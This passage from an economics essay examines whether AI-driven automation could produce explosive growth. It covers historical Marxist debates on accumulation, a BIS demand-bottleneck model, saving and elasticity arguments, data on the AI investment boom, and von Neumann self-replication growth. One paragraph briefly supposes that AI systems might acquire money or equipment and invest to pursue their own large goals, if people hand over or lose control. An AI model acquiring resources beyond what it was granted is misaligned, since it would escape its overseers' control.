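Socialist economists argued over the same possibility more than a century ago. In a 1901 book on commercial crises in England, the Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky worked from Karl Marx's numerical tables, which divide an economy into one branch that makes machines and materials and another that makes consumer goods. He concluded that production creates its own market as long as the branches grow in the right proportions, and that total demand could rise even while total consumption fell.

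Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes Tugan-Baranovsky's most extreme case, in which machines replace every worker except one, who keeps them all running. The capitalists cut their own consumption in order to accumulate more. The economy then produces coal and iron to produce more coal and iron until the minerals run out, so the only limit on growth is physical.

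In *The Accumulation of Capital*, the Marxist theorist and revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg granted that the sums worked on paper, but objected that they left out any reason to accumulate. Workers can spend only their wages, and capitalists who spend their profits on themselves are not accumulating. She asked who the new consumers were that production kept growing to serve. Without them, she wrote, capitalists were making machines to make machines, "to no purpose whatever".

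She also made a more technical argument by changing Marx's table so that productivity rose and machines made up a growing part of costs. By the fourth year, the economy was short of machines and materials worth 88 and had unsold consumer goods worth 88. This result depends on the table's rigid requirement that each branch reinvest in its own growth, and in a form determined by what it produces. An economy whose robots could sew shirts one month and assemble other robots the next could more easily correct the mismatch.

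Bukharin disagreed with both Luxemburg and Tugan-Baranovsky. He held, against Luxemburg, that accumulation was possible, though crises would interrupt it. Tugan-Baranovsky, he argued, ignored what machines are used for. If coal and iron only produce more coal and iron, the process serves no human want, and the last worker might as well do nothing. If some of the coal and iron goes to textile mills and breweries, they will make far more cloth and beer than the capitalists can consume.

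Tugan-Baranovsky assumes that owners will keep reinvesting without expecting anyone to consume more, and that industries will expand in step. Luxemburg assumes that investment depends on buyers outside the circle of investors, and that owners will stop investing once they expect no such buyers. They disagree about what owners want, which neither the national accounts nor Domar's arithmetic can settle. The extreme case had little practical importance in their day because machines needed workers, and Luxemburg notes that even Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that total wages were rising. Machines that could build machines would make his case a practical possibility.

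### A bottleneck in consumer demand

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), gives Luxemburg's objection a modern form. It argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output and shrink the consumer market, reducing the returns that pay for further innovation in AI. Unlike the slump in Imas's example, the danger here is that firms might stop developing the next round of AI even if they kept their existing machines busy.

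In the model described in the BIS's 2026 annual report, production consists of many tasks, and AI capital can take over a rising share of them. Workers and capital owners belong to separate households, and workers spend a larger share of any extra income. A firm pays to create a new product or automate another task only if it expects the profits to cover the cost. It can therefore give up on a project when it expects a smaller market, before the market has shrunk.

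Rungcharoenkitkul uses standard values for productivity growth, profit margins, product turnover and how long an innovator's profits last. He matches labour's share of income and the natural rate of interest to data from before transformative AI. He then varies how many tasks AI can automate and how much innovation depends on consumer demand, which gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Growth of output | Labour's share of income | Natural rate of interest |
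|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2 percent a year, because labour remains the scarce input | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Stays at its earlier level |
| Bounded productivity boost | Rises permanently by a fixed margin | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating as AI improves itself | Falls towards zero | Rises |
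| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2 percent as automation stalls | Falls substantially, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its earlier level |

The last two scenarios could be hard to tell apart for the first few years because growth and interest rates rise in both. They diverge once displaced workers have cut their spending enough to make the next innovation unprofitable.

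The earlier examples of economies that invest 90 percent and 30 percent of their output help show when that would happen. Machines in both earn 40 percent a year after wear, so a firm would value a sale next year at about 71 percent of a sale today. Valued this way, all future consumption is worth 280 in both economies. Whatever owners don't consume now earns 40 percent and lets them consume more later, so extra investment postpones consumption without reducing its present value. The same would be true if owners consumed any other fixed share of output above zero.

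An innovator may not be able to wait that long. The first five years of consumption are worth 47 in the economy that invests 90 percent and 214 in the other, so a firm whose product will be obsolete in five years faces a consumer market less than a quarter as large. A firm that could count on its profits forever would lose nothing. According to the BIS, which scenario occurs depends partly on how quickly AI products become obsolete and how quickly competition erodes margins, both of which are uncertain. AI products have so far become obsolete quickly, which makes the bottleneck scenario more likely.

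The remaining uncertainty is how much innovators depend on consumers. The designer of a better mining robot sells to mines, and a chip designer sells to data centres. If most of the reward for innovation came from expanding firms, a small consumer market would matter much less. Luxemburg would reply that the mine's ore must eventually go into something consumers buy, such as a car, but that reply works only if nobody wants the ore for another purpose.

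The bottleneck scenario ends in slow growth, so it limits how fast output grows without setting a maximum. But automation stalls in this scenario while people still do some of the work, which could stop the loop from closing. Transfers or public dividends could prevent the stall by enlarging the consumer market.

### Who else would want the machines

Imas imagines island owners who stop building machines once they have enough fish and coconuts, but real owners often keep accumulating long after they have more than they can spend.

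But a desire for wealth does not always create demand for machines. The owners in Fornaro and Wolf's model want wealth too, and their economy still slumps without help from the central bank. An owner can hold wealth as land, old paintings or shares in existing companies, and bidding for these raises their prices without employing more workers or machines. High share prices can encourage firms to build, but only if the firms expect new machines to be worth more than they cost.

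This could matter even if very few owners wanted machines. In the numerical example, suppose that the owners of 99 percent of the capital reinvest 30 percent of their income, so their capital grows by 5 percent a year. The owner of the remaining 1 percent reinvests everything, so that capital grows by 40 percent a year. After 16 years, that owner holds more than half of all capital. The calculation assumes that the extra machines stay as productive as the first ones, which is easiest to imagine if the owner uses them to build more machines directly. An owner who controlled the whole chain from mines to robot factories would need no customers.

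States have a stronger reason than most private owners to build without regard to consumers. If two equally large countries had the technology in the example, and one invested 90 percent of output while the other invested 30, the first would be 12 times as large as the second after ten years. A government that feared its neighbour would feel strong pressure to keep up. Weapons add nothing to the loop, but a state that wants many weapons in ten years should first build factories that build factories. Soviet planners reasoned similarly when they held back consumption to expand heavy industry. Boianovsky notes that the planning models they used from the late 1920s resembled Domar's growth model in some respects.

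Companies may also invest because they fear being left behind. The BIS thinks this partly explains current spending on AI, since firms expect a few companies with superior technology to dominate the market. In its model of such a contest, competition pushes investment up until the industry's total gain shrinks, and the gain can turn negative if AI disappoints. This demand doesn't depend on the industry's overall profits, but it does depend on lenders and shareholders, who expect to get their money back from sales. The companies also assume that there will be a market to dominate, so rivalry between firms is a weaker substitute for consumer spending than rivalry between states.

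AI systems themselves might become buyers. A system that controlled money or equipment could use more computing power to pursue almost any large goal, so it might invest even if it had no interest in consumer goods. This would require people to give AI systems control over resources or to lose control of them, and it is the most speculative of these possibilities.

Weak consumer demand could permanently stop AI capital from growing only if all these buyers were absent or too small to matter. That seems unlikely over decades, given how quickly a determined minority could grow. Over a few years, it is quite possible that the buyers would be too small, because they would have to replace the spending of several billion consumers and then raise their own spending by a third every year.

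### When owners save too little

The capital stock can also shrink. In the numerical example, this happens if people save less than 20 percent of output, because investment no longer replaces what wears out. In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues argue that automation could push an economy in this direction. They conclude that smart machines can, under certain conditions, leave everyone worse off in the long run.

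In a life-cycle model, young people work and save for retirement, and old people live off their savings. Suppose the young earn 100 and save 30, and the old spend all their wealth before they die. The next generation then has machines worth 30. If robots push wages down to 60 and the young still save 30 percent, the next generation has machines worth only 18. Today's old people gain from the higher return on their capital and spend the gain. The next generation has less capital to work with, so it earns less and buys less of what machines can make.

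In this simplified case, each machine would have to become two-thirds more productive for 18 to produce as much as 30 did. A smaller improvement that cuts wages this much lowers output, and a larger one raises it. In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) similarly find that, in some versions of their model, small innovations reduce the welfare of later generations and large ones increase it. Harm is more likely when the saving rate is low. In *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda show that more productive robots can, by lowering wages, reduce even the output of robots after a generation.

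In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff criticises a rival framework for treating the economy as a single agent. Such an agent bears the workers' losses but also receives the owners' gains, and it can keep saving, so the framework leaves out the harm one generation can do to the next.

This result depends heavily on the life-cycle assumption, though. If machines did everything and wages fell to zero, the young would save nothing, and in the strict version of the model the entire capital stock would disappear with its elderly owners. In reality, rich people leave fortunes to their heirs, and companies can reinvest profits indefinitely, as could a sovereign wealth fund. The more concentrated the ownership of machines, the less likely this collapse seems, because very rich owners consume a small part of their income.

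This failure requires owners to consume so much that the capital stock shrinks, whereas the demand bottleneck requires them to reinvest so much that consumers disappear. Benzell and colleagues think carefully designed redistribution can prevent the harm from the first, but in their model it works by giving the young more to save, while a shortage of demand calls for giving money to people who will spend it. Benzell and colleagues also warn that blunt measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights or restricting labour supply, could make matters worse.

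### What the AI investment boom shows so far

AI investment is already large relative to the US economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the railroad, highway and telecommunications booms took up.

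The data-centre boom has had a small effect on total demand in the United States. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without it. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. Rising share prices during the build-out also made households richer and encouraged them to spend. With that included, the boom raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

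US spending on imports adds to demand abroad rather than in the United States. The BIS finds that the AI boom increased demand for exports from Asia, especially chips and data storage. The extra demand worldwide must therefore be larger than Furman's figure for the United States suggests.

His simulation also illustrates Domar's point about growth on a small scale. If the extra data-centre spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, its effect on output levels off too, at about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028. If spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, the effect reaches 0.7 percent. The simulation covers only the demand half of Domar's condition, because Furman leaves out whatever the new data centres add to productivity.

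AI investment has partly replaced other investment, not only consumption. Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982, but private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP. Spending on new factories is down 22 percent over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs. The US economy was already near full employment with inflation above target, so the Federal Reserve had reason to keep interest rates higher, which discourages other building. A shortage of demand would appear under roughly the opposite conditions.

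Some of the money invested in AI returns to the investors as revenue. Chip makers and cloud companies buy stakes in AI laboratories, which commit in return to buying chips and computing power for years ahead. According to the BIS, such arrangements account for a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue. Luxemburg might have recognised this pattern, although the laboratories also have paying users outside these arrangements. The five largest cloud companies are set to spend more than a trillion dollars on AI over 2025 and 2026. Their earnings cannot cover this, and some have begun to borrow.

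In Furman's model, if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The BIS is more worried, because the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom were all based on real technical breakthroughs and all ended in recession. It also thinks that debt and high share prices could add to the damage from a fall in AI investment. The canals and railways remained in use after their investors lost money, so an AI bust would more likely delay the growth of AI capital than end it.

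The amount that firms invest is also a clue to how much growth they expect, since they must pay for data centres long before they know what the centres will earn. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that current investment implies between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional cumulative GDP growth by 2030, with AI making up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy by then. Over the long term, it finds expected growth of about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. That is more than three times the historical trend but far below the 30 percent that counts as explosive. If firms are also building to keep up with their rivals, as the BIS suspects, their spending overstates the growth they expect.

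## What people would still pay for as machine-made goods become cheap

Weak demand is easier to fix when households lack income than when they have plenty of money and want nothing more. Wages, dividends or transfers would let households without income buy what they want, but no central bank or treasury can give people new wants. If every household had all it wanted, consumption would stop growing however widely people shared the income.

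Growth can slow well before people run out of wants. This can happen if they want little more of what machines make and spend the money they save, as those goods get cheaper, on things that machines cannot make or that they prefer to get from other people. Output then depends on the supply of those things, and adding machines does little to raise it.

### Enough light

Satiation is the point at which people want little more of a good however cheap it becomes. Artificial light is a useful example because its price has fallen so far. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle cites estimates that people had to work three hours to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, but less than half a second by the late twentieth. The price in working time therefore fell more than 20,000-fold.

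Suppose a family in 1850 worked half an hour a day to pay for ten minutes of light. At the later price, half an hour of work would buy 3,600 hours of light, enough to keep 150 reading lamps on all day and night. A family that used only 20 lamps for five hours a day would have 600 times as much light as the 1850 family and would earn it in under a minute. Electricity for all purposes, including light, is now only about 2 percent of UK GDP.

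Food followed a similar path. In 2018, an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. The economist Benjamin Jones gave this example in his comments on Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on whether AI could raise growth to 30 percent a year. Farming once made up about half of GDP and now makes up a couple of percent. The better an industry gets at making something people have enough of, the less its next improvement adds to GDP.

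The usual reply is that people who have enough of one thing find something else to buy. When light became cheap, people used it for floodlit stadiums and illuminated motorways, which nobody in 1850 could have paid for. Davidson's example of a future want is a much longer life. In his exchange with Jones, he argues that if people had no further use for cheap services, AI systems could turn to research on ageing, and he asks how much people would pay to live for more than a thousand years. Health is a strong example because it is hard to imagine having enough of it.

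Even without new goods, most people are far from satiated. Davidson puts average output at about $10,000 per person a year, while some people spend more than $1 million. Output would have to grow a hundredfold for everyone to spend $1 million a year, and ten-thousandfold if people were satiated only at $100 million. At 2 percent annual growth, that would take about 230 years for the first level and 465 for the second, so satiation at those levels hardly matters to us. At 30 percent, it would take about 18 and 35 years.

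Jones doubted that AI would raise the rest of the world to rich people's incomes, since many countries are poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights. Davidson replied that AI could at least supply the skilled labour those countries lack. Even if incomes did rise that far, there would not be enough people for everyone to employ a chef and two nannies, as someone with a million dollars a year can now. Robots would have to do that work, and customers would have to accept them in place of people.

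### Two goods, one of them nearly free

In a small model, people spend 100 a year, half on machine-made goods and half on services that other people perform. The machine-made goods then become much cheaper, while the price of the services stays the same.

What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between the two kinds of purchase. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of machine-made goods makes people buy only about 5 percent more of them relative to services. They therefore end up spending less on them. If p is the new price of machine-made goods as a fraction of the old one, and σ is the elasticity, then

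spending on machine-made goods / spending on services = p^(1−σ)

With a hundredfold fall in price, p is 0.01 and the ratio is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1. Spending on machine-made goods drops from 50 percent of the total to about 9 percent. The cost of living, starting from 1, becomes

(0.5 × p^(1−σ) + 0.5)^(1/(1−σ)) = 0.55² ≈ 0.30

so the same 100 buys about 3.3 times as much as before. If the machine-made goods were free, the cost of living would be 0.5², or 0.25, and real income would be four times its old level. No further progress in making those goods could raise it any higher.

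| Elasticity of substitution | Machine-made goods' share of spending after a 100-fold price fall | Real income after a 100-fold price fall | Real income after a 10,000-fold price fall | Real income if the goods were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 3.3 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
| 1.25 | 76% | 19 times | 915 times | No limit |
| 2 | 99% | 50 times | 5,000 times | No limit |

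When the elasticity is above one, people shift their spending towards whatever gets cheaper, so the services become a small part of the budget and the ceiling disappears.

When the elasticity is below one, the ceiling on real income depends mostly on the share of spending that goes to things machines can make. If that share were 90 percent of today's spending and machines could eventually make those things for free, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 would be a hundredfold rise in real income instead of fourfold. At 99 percent, it would be ten-thousandfold. New goods also raise the ceiling. If existing machine-made goods are already free, and a new one attracts half of all spending before it becomes free too, real income rises fourfold again by the same arithmetic. Ten such products in succession would raise it about a millionfold.

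The calculation also assumes that the supply of services can grow. Spending on them rises from 50 to 91 while their price stays the same, so people must be performing 1.8 times as many, presumably because workers have moved from the machine-made sector. If the other half of spending went on something in fixed supply, such as seats at a cup final, free machine-made goods would only double real output.

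Growth can be fast before it stops at a low ceiling. If machine-made goods became free within five years, the fourfold gain would average about 32 percent a year, which is explosive growth by the usual definition.

### Nordhaus's test

One way to find out which case in the table we are in is to check whether something's share of spending rises or falls when it becomes much cheaper. A rising share points to an elasticity above one, and a falling share to an elasticity below one.

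In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus treats how easily information can replace conventional inputs as the key question for any growth explosion. In his model, information capital improves by 10 percent a year and the workforce stays constant. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes it, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between the two is enough to make growth accelerate, even though innovation never speeds up. Capital gradually takes a larger share of income, so its rapid improvement adds more and more to growth.

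Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and the data contradicted four of them. One prediction was that productivity growth would be speeding up, but it was slowing down. *Are we approaching the singularity?* reports that he concluded a sharp break in growth was not likely before 2100.

Computers provide a cleaner test, because hardly anything else has become cheaper so fast for so long. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50 million-fold since the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US business income going to owners of computing equipment rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below one would produce such a fall. Their data come from late 2024, before most of the boom in data centres.

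These tests measure only how well past machines could substitute for other things. Cheaper spreadsheets left nurses' share of spending intact because a spreadsheet is a poor substitute for a nurse, but a capable robot might be a good one. The measured elasticity could therefore rise as machines improve, and we would not be able to predict that rise from transistor prices.

### Tasks that people still do

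The same logic applies to the tasks involved in making things. A building site with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs someone to lay the pipes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build this into a growth model with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, so that each task is hard to replace with more of another. If machines began to do some tasks for nothing, and the supply of everything else stayed fixed, output would rise by a factor of

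(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

where c is the share of costs that those tasks account for today. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited free cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth.

Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed over an elasticity of this kind. Jones calculated that AI with infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50 percent. Davidson got a fourfold increase using an elasticity of two-thirds, which he considered standard. By the formula above, Jones's figure would require an elasticity of about 0.37. Neither value is unreasonable, but the choice between them determines whether output grows in a brief spurt or doubles twice.

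In the full model, research also gets easier as machines take over its tasks, which leads to better machines and further automation. To estimate how fast this happens, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over at different dates. They call this measurement "heroic". By their figures, machines performed a third of tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and they have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have.

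They then simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues as it has across the business sector, and growth rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. By 2060 people are only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a human.

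In both futures, long-run growth depends on whether some tasks can never be automated. If about 3 percent can't be, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can take over every task, growth explodes. In the slower future, the two cases would be indistinguishable for 75 years.

The results are sensitive to the elasticity and to the estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti's January version used an elasticity of 0.5, and growth in its slow future eventually exploded even when people kept a vanishingly small set of tasks. The March version uses 0.3, and growth in the same case settles at 19 percent a year after a very long climb. Neither outcome limits output much, so the model is better evidence that growth takes decades to speed up than that output has a limit.

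Critics mostly dispute the predicted speed of growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the assumption that hard-to-automate tasks hold everything else back. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that the fast scenario now reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, but expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will come earlier than the model allows. A model described by Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, also gives much faster growth, possibly more than 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated.

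Output could still be limited in such a case. In the two-good model with an elasticity of 0.5, real income would roughly double if the goods that make up 30 percent of spending became free. An economy growing 20 percent a year would double in about four years. To grow further, it would need machines to take over the production of something else.

### What stays scarce

People might keep some tasks because machines may be bad at them for a while. Jones and Tonetti mention rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. People might keep professional sport for a different reason. Engineers could surely build a robot that throws a ball faster than any human, but few people would pay to watch it pitch.

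Engineering can remove the first kind of obstacle but not the second. Coyle expects value to move towards human relationships, trust and handmade things once machine-made output is almost free. According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, such limits may hold growth back and leave plenty of room for people to earn a living, however good the technology becomes.

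The limit on output depends on how much people now spend on such things. Suppose it is 5 percent of all spending, the elasticity is 0.5, and everything else becomes free. If the number of people doing this work stayed the same, output could rise 20-fold. If everyone who lost a job elsewhere took up this work, its workforce would grow 20-fold and output could rise 400-fold, or between eight and nine doublings. At 20 percent of spending, the limits would be fivefold and 25-fold. Tastes could also shift in either direction; people who grew up with robot nurses, for example, might not want human ones.

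Land and status are scarcer still, because no amount of labour can produce more of them. A restaurant has only one best table. When everyone gets richer, the price of that table rises, but this doesn't raise real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes. Still, someone who sells a beachfront plot for a hundred times its old price has to spend or invest the proceeds, and could use them to buy machines.

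The desire for status can also increase demand for machine-made goods. An owner who wants the longest yacht in the harbour will want a longer one as soon as a neighbour gets one that surpasses it, so this kind of demand has no natural limit.

People may also take some of their gains as free time, as they have done since the nineteenth century. Today this reduces output because people work fewer hours. Once machines did the work, shorter hours would have little effect on output, except in services that only people can provide.

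Coyle thinks studies of AI should start by asking what the extra productivity will be for. Few ask this, and most start by estimating how much more productive AI will make the economy. In her view, growth comes from problems that people still want solved, and a problem stops adding to growth once it is solved. Before Gutenberg, scribes across Europe may have produced 50,000 manuscripts a year, and within 50 years of the first press, printers were producing millions of books. Printing is now half a percent of UK GDP, though a scribe might reasonably have predicted that it would come to drive economic growth.

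This is good evidence that AI services will end up cheap and take a small share of spending. It is weaker evidence about total growth, because printing replaced scribes and little else. People who would once have been scribes could become printers, teachers or clerks, and their work in those jobs added to the economy. If AI could also do the jobs people moved into, growth would not be limited by the supply of human labour, but it would still require people who wanted what AI produced.

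### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The fullest recent case against a growth explosion comes from two economists who expect AI itself to keep improving very quickly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of more than 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, while insisting that this is not a forecast. They accept that growth theory allows an explosion, and that a slightly modified textbook model will produce one. But they think that five things would all have to be true:

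- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People go on spending heavily on whatever AI has automated.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents driven by AI do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The two-good model is about the second condition. Moll and Imas think this condition could fail because of messy jobs that are hard to automate fully, goods whose value lies in a human relationship, and scarce physical inputs. Any good that consumers want and machines cannot make entirely by themselves is enough for the condition to fail. The third condition combines the slump and the investment problem, which policy and determined investors could overcome.

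The fifth condition probably isn't necessary, which weakens the argument. With full automation, a saving rate of 30 percent and machines that each produce output equal to their own value every year, the simple economy described at the start grows by 20 percent a year without technical progress. The fourth condition is also easier to meet than it sounds. Cyber incidents would have to destroy about a twelfth of output every year to cut growth from 20 percent to 10, because a one-time loss lowers output but not its later growth rate. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first two conditions and the investment half of the third.

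Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast incomes will grow. Expecting Americans to be twice as rich in 15 years means expecting growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Benjamin Jones similarly pointed out that 30 percent growth would raise incomes a thousandfold in 25 years, while Americans' incomes today are only about a hundred times the level needed to avoid starvation.

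The exercise helps catch careless forecasts, but it mostly measures what people find easy to imagine. Davidson replied to Jones that economists in 1600 could have wrongly dismissed 3 percent growth on the same grounds, since it meant the economy would double about every 25 years.

According to Moll and Imas, Moll has bet money that real GDP per person in the United States will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is easier to win than their argument suggests, because growth of 12 percent a year would refute the argument but Moll would still win. The bet also ends about halfway through the period they discuss. Losing it would therefore be strong evidence against their argument, while winning it would be much weaker evidence in favor.

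### Spending on AI so far

AI services seem at first to pass Nordhaus's test easily. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Yet spending has risen steeply. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reported that the AI developer Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion that quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier.

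Taken at face value, a 13-fold fall in price and a 12-fold rise in spending mean that customers bought about 156 times as much. An elasticity of about 2 would produce that increase, and the table shows no ceiling at an elasticity of 2.

But the figure doesn't isolate how people respond to a lower price for the same thing, because spending also rose for other reasons. The price is for a fixed level of ability, while many customers were paying for new models that could do things no model could do a year earlier. Others had never used AI at work before, and some may have switched to Anthropic from its competitors. Computing equipment's share of income also grew in the late 1990s, then fell by almost a third.

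Spending on AI could also rise steeply now for a more basic reason, even if the elasticity that matters in the long run is well below one. Software and the clerk it replaces are close substitutes, so a small price advantage can move the whole job to software. Spending on AI then grows as employers shift money to it from wages. Once AI does nearly all the clerical work, a further fall in price can raise spending only if people want more clerical work. The elasticity can be very high within a task but low between tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. In such an economy, spending on AI would rise steeply and later fall.

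The revenue figures show that customers are far from satiated with AI at present prices, but not whether they will still want more when it costs a thousandth as much. A better indicator would be spending on the tasks that AI took over first. If companies spend more in total on translation or customer support after automating it, counting both wages and software, demand for that work is elastic. If the total shrinks, demand is inelastic, as it is for corn.

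### More machines than GDP records

Suppose the pessimistic case is right and the elasticity is 0.5. In the two-good model, a hundredfold fall in price raised real income 3.3-fold, but people bought 18 times as many machine-made goods. Measured output growth depends on which prices are used to add up the goods. At the old prices, output grew tenfold, because every machine-made item counts as much as it did when it was expensive. At the new prices, it only doubled. Statistical agencies update the prices regularly, which gives growth of close to 3.3-fold.

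As machine-made goods get cheaper, the gap between growth in their quantity and growth in real GDP keeps widening. If their price halves every year, their quantity rises by 66 percent and real GDP by 37 percent in the first year. In the eleventh year, the quantity still rises by 43 percent, but GDP grows by less than 2 percent because machine-made goods have shrunk to 3 percent of spending. GDP never passes four times its starting level, even though the quantity grows without limit.

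Chad Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) describes the same gap in computing. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert, so the large gains in growth won't arrive until most of the difficult tasks are automated. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on his work to argue that AI could advance rapidly and change a great deal while its effect on total growth looks modest for a couple of decades. It adds that possible gains in health get far less attention than jobs and output. A nearly free cure would greatly improve people's lives while adding little to GDP.

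Whether more machine-made goods require more machines depends on why the goods became cheap. If machines cost a hundredth as much to build but each does the same amount of work, producing 18 times as many goods takes 18 times as many machines. If each machine instead does a hundred times as much work, fewer than a fifth as many machines can do 18 times the original work.

Buyers other than households could also create demand, even if households already have all the lamps they want. In his exchange with Benjamin Jones, Davidson distinguishes growth in what people consume from growth in an economy whose output also includes whatever AI systems and robots consume. He thinks the second could continue at 30 percent a year for longer. Owners and governments might buy machines for their own purposes too.

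A ceiling on real consumption therefore puts only a loose limit on AI capital. Suppose real output could never exceed four times today's level, 30 percent of it was saved, and 10 percent of capital wore out each year. By the earlier formula, capital could then be worth up to 12 times today's annual output. Because this limit applies to the capital's value, the number of chips and robots could keep growing as long as they keep getting cheaper, until their makers run short of something physical.

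## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Long before chip and robot makers run short of anything, they have to wait for new equipment to be built. A new robot factory needs steel, electricity and a building, and existing machines have to produce all of them. However strong demand is, the stock of machines can grow only as fast as existing factories, mines and power plants can reproduce themselves.

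The rate at which an automated economy could copy itself is a ceiling on its growth rate. In the simple economy described at the start, where A is yearly output per unit of capital and d is depreciation, the ceiling is A − d, the growth rate when owners reinvest everything. To find A for a real economy, we need to know what each industry uses from all the others.

### Goods made from other goods

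The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in the 1930s. His paper *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) describes an economy that produces goods "in the first place from each other", as when coal goes into steel and steel goes into coal mines. Each process uses up a set of goods at the start of a period and yields another set at the end. *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* (Peskin, 2019) points out that the model does not separate producers from consumers. Workers' food is one more input, like fuel for a furnace, and everything left over goes into the next period's production.

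Suppose that every process expands by the same factor each period. The economy can keep this up only if, for every good,

amount produced this period ≥ growth factor × amount used this period

because the next period's processes will need that much more of it. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate at which some mix of processes meets this condition for all goods at once. A surplus of steel doesn't help if electricity falls short.

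Von Neumann assumed that labour and natural resources could expand without limit. This was plainly untrue of workers in his day. If machines did all the work, labour could expand without limit, but natural resources such as ore and oil still could not.

### A table with two industries

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

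A table for an economy with only two industries, power and machinery, might look like this. Machines do all the work, and a tenth of them wear out each year.

| Needed for one unit of yearly output | Power plants | Machinery factories |
|---|---|---|
| Power used up | 0 | 0.5 |
| Machines installed | 4 | 1 |

The factories use 100 machines and 50 units of power to make 100 new machines a year. The power plants need 200 machines to supply that power. The economy has 300 machines in use, and 30 of them wear out each year. Replacing those leaves 70 of the new machines for expansion, so the economy grows by 70/300, or 23 percent a year.

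No other mix can sustain faster growth. If 200 of the machines stood in factories and only 100 in power plants, the plants would supply 25 units of power, enough to make 50 machines. Thirty of those would replace machines that wore out, and the other 20 would make the economy 7 percent larger. Three-quarters of the factory machines would be idle.

For a larger table, the same balance has to hold in every industry:

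output = goods used up + replacements for worn-out capital + g × capital in use

Here g is the growth rate. With hundreds of industries, finding the highest g is a standard linear algebra problem (g is an eigenvalue), and the solution also gives the size each industry must have.

### The American economy as a copying machine

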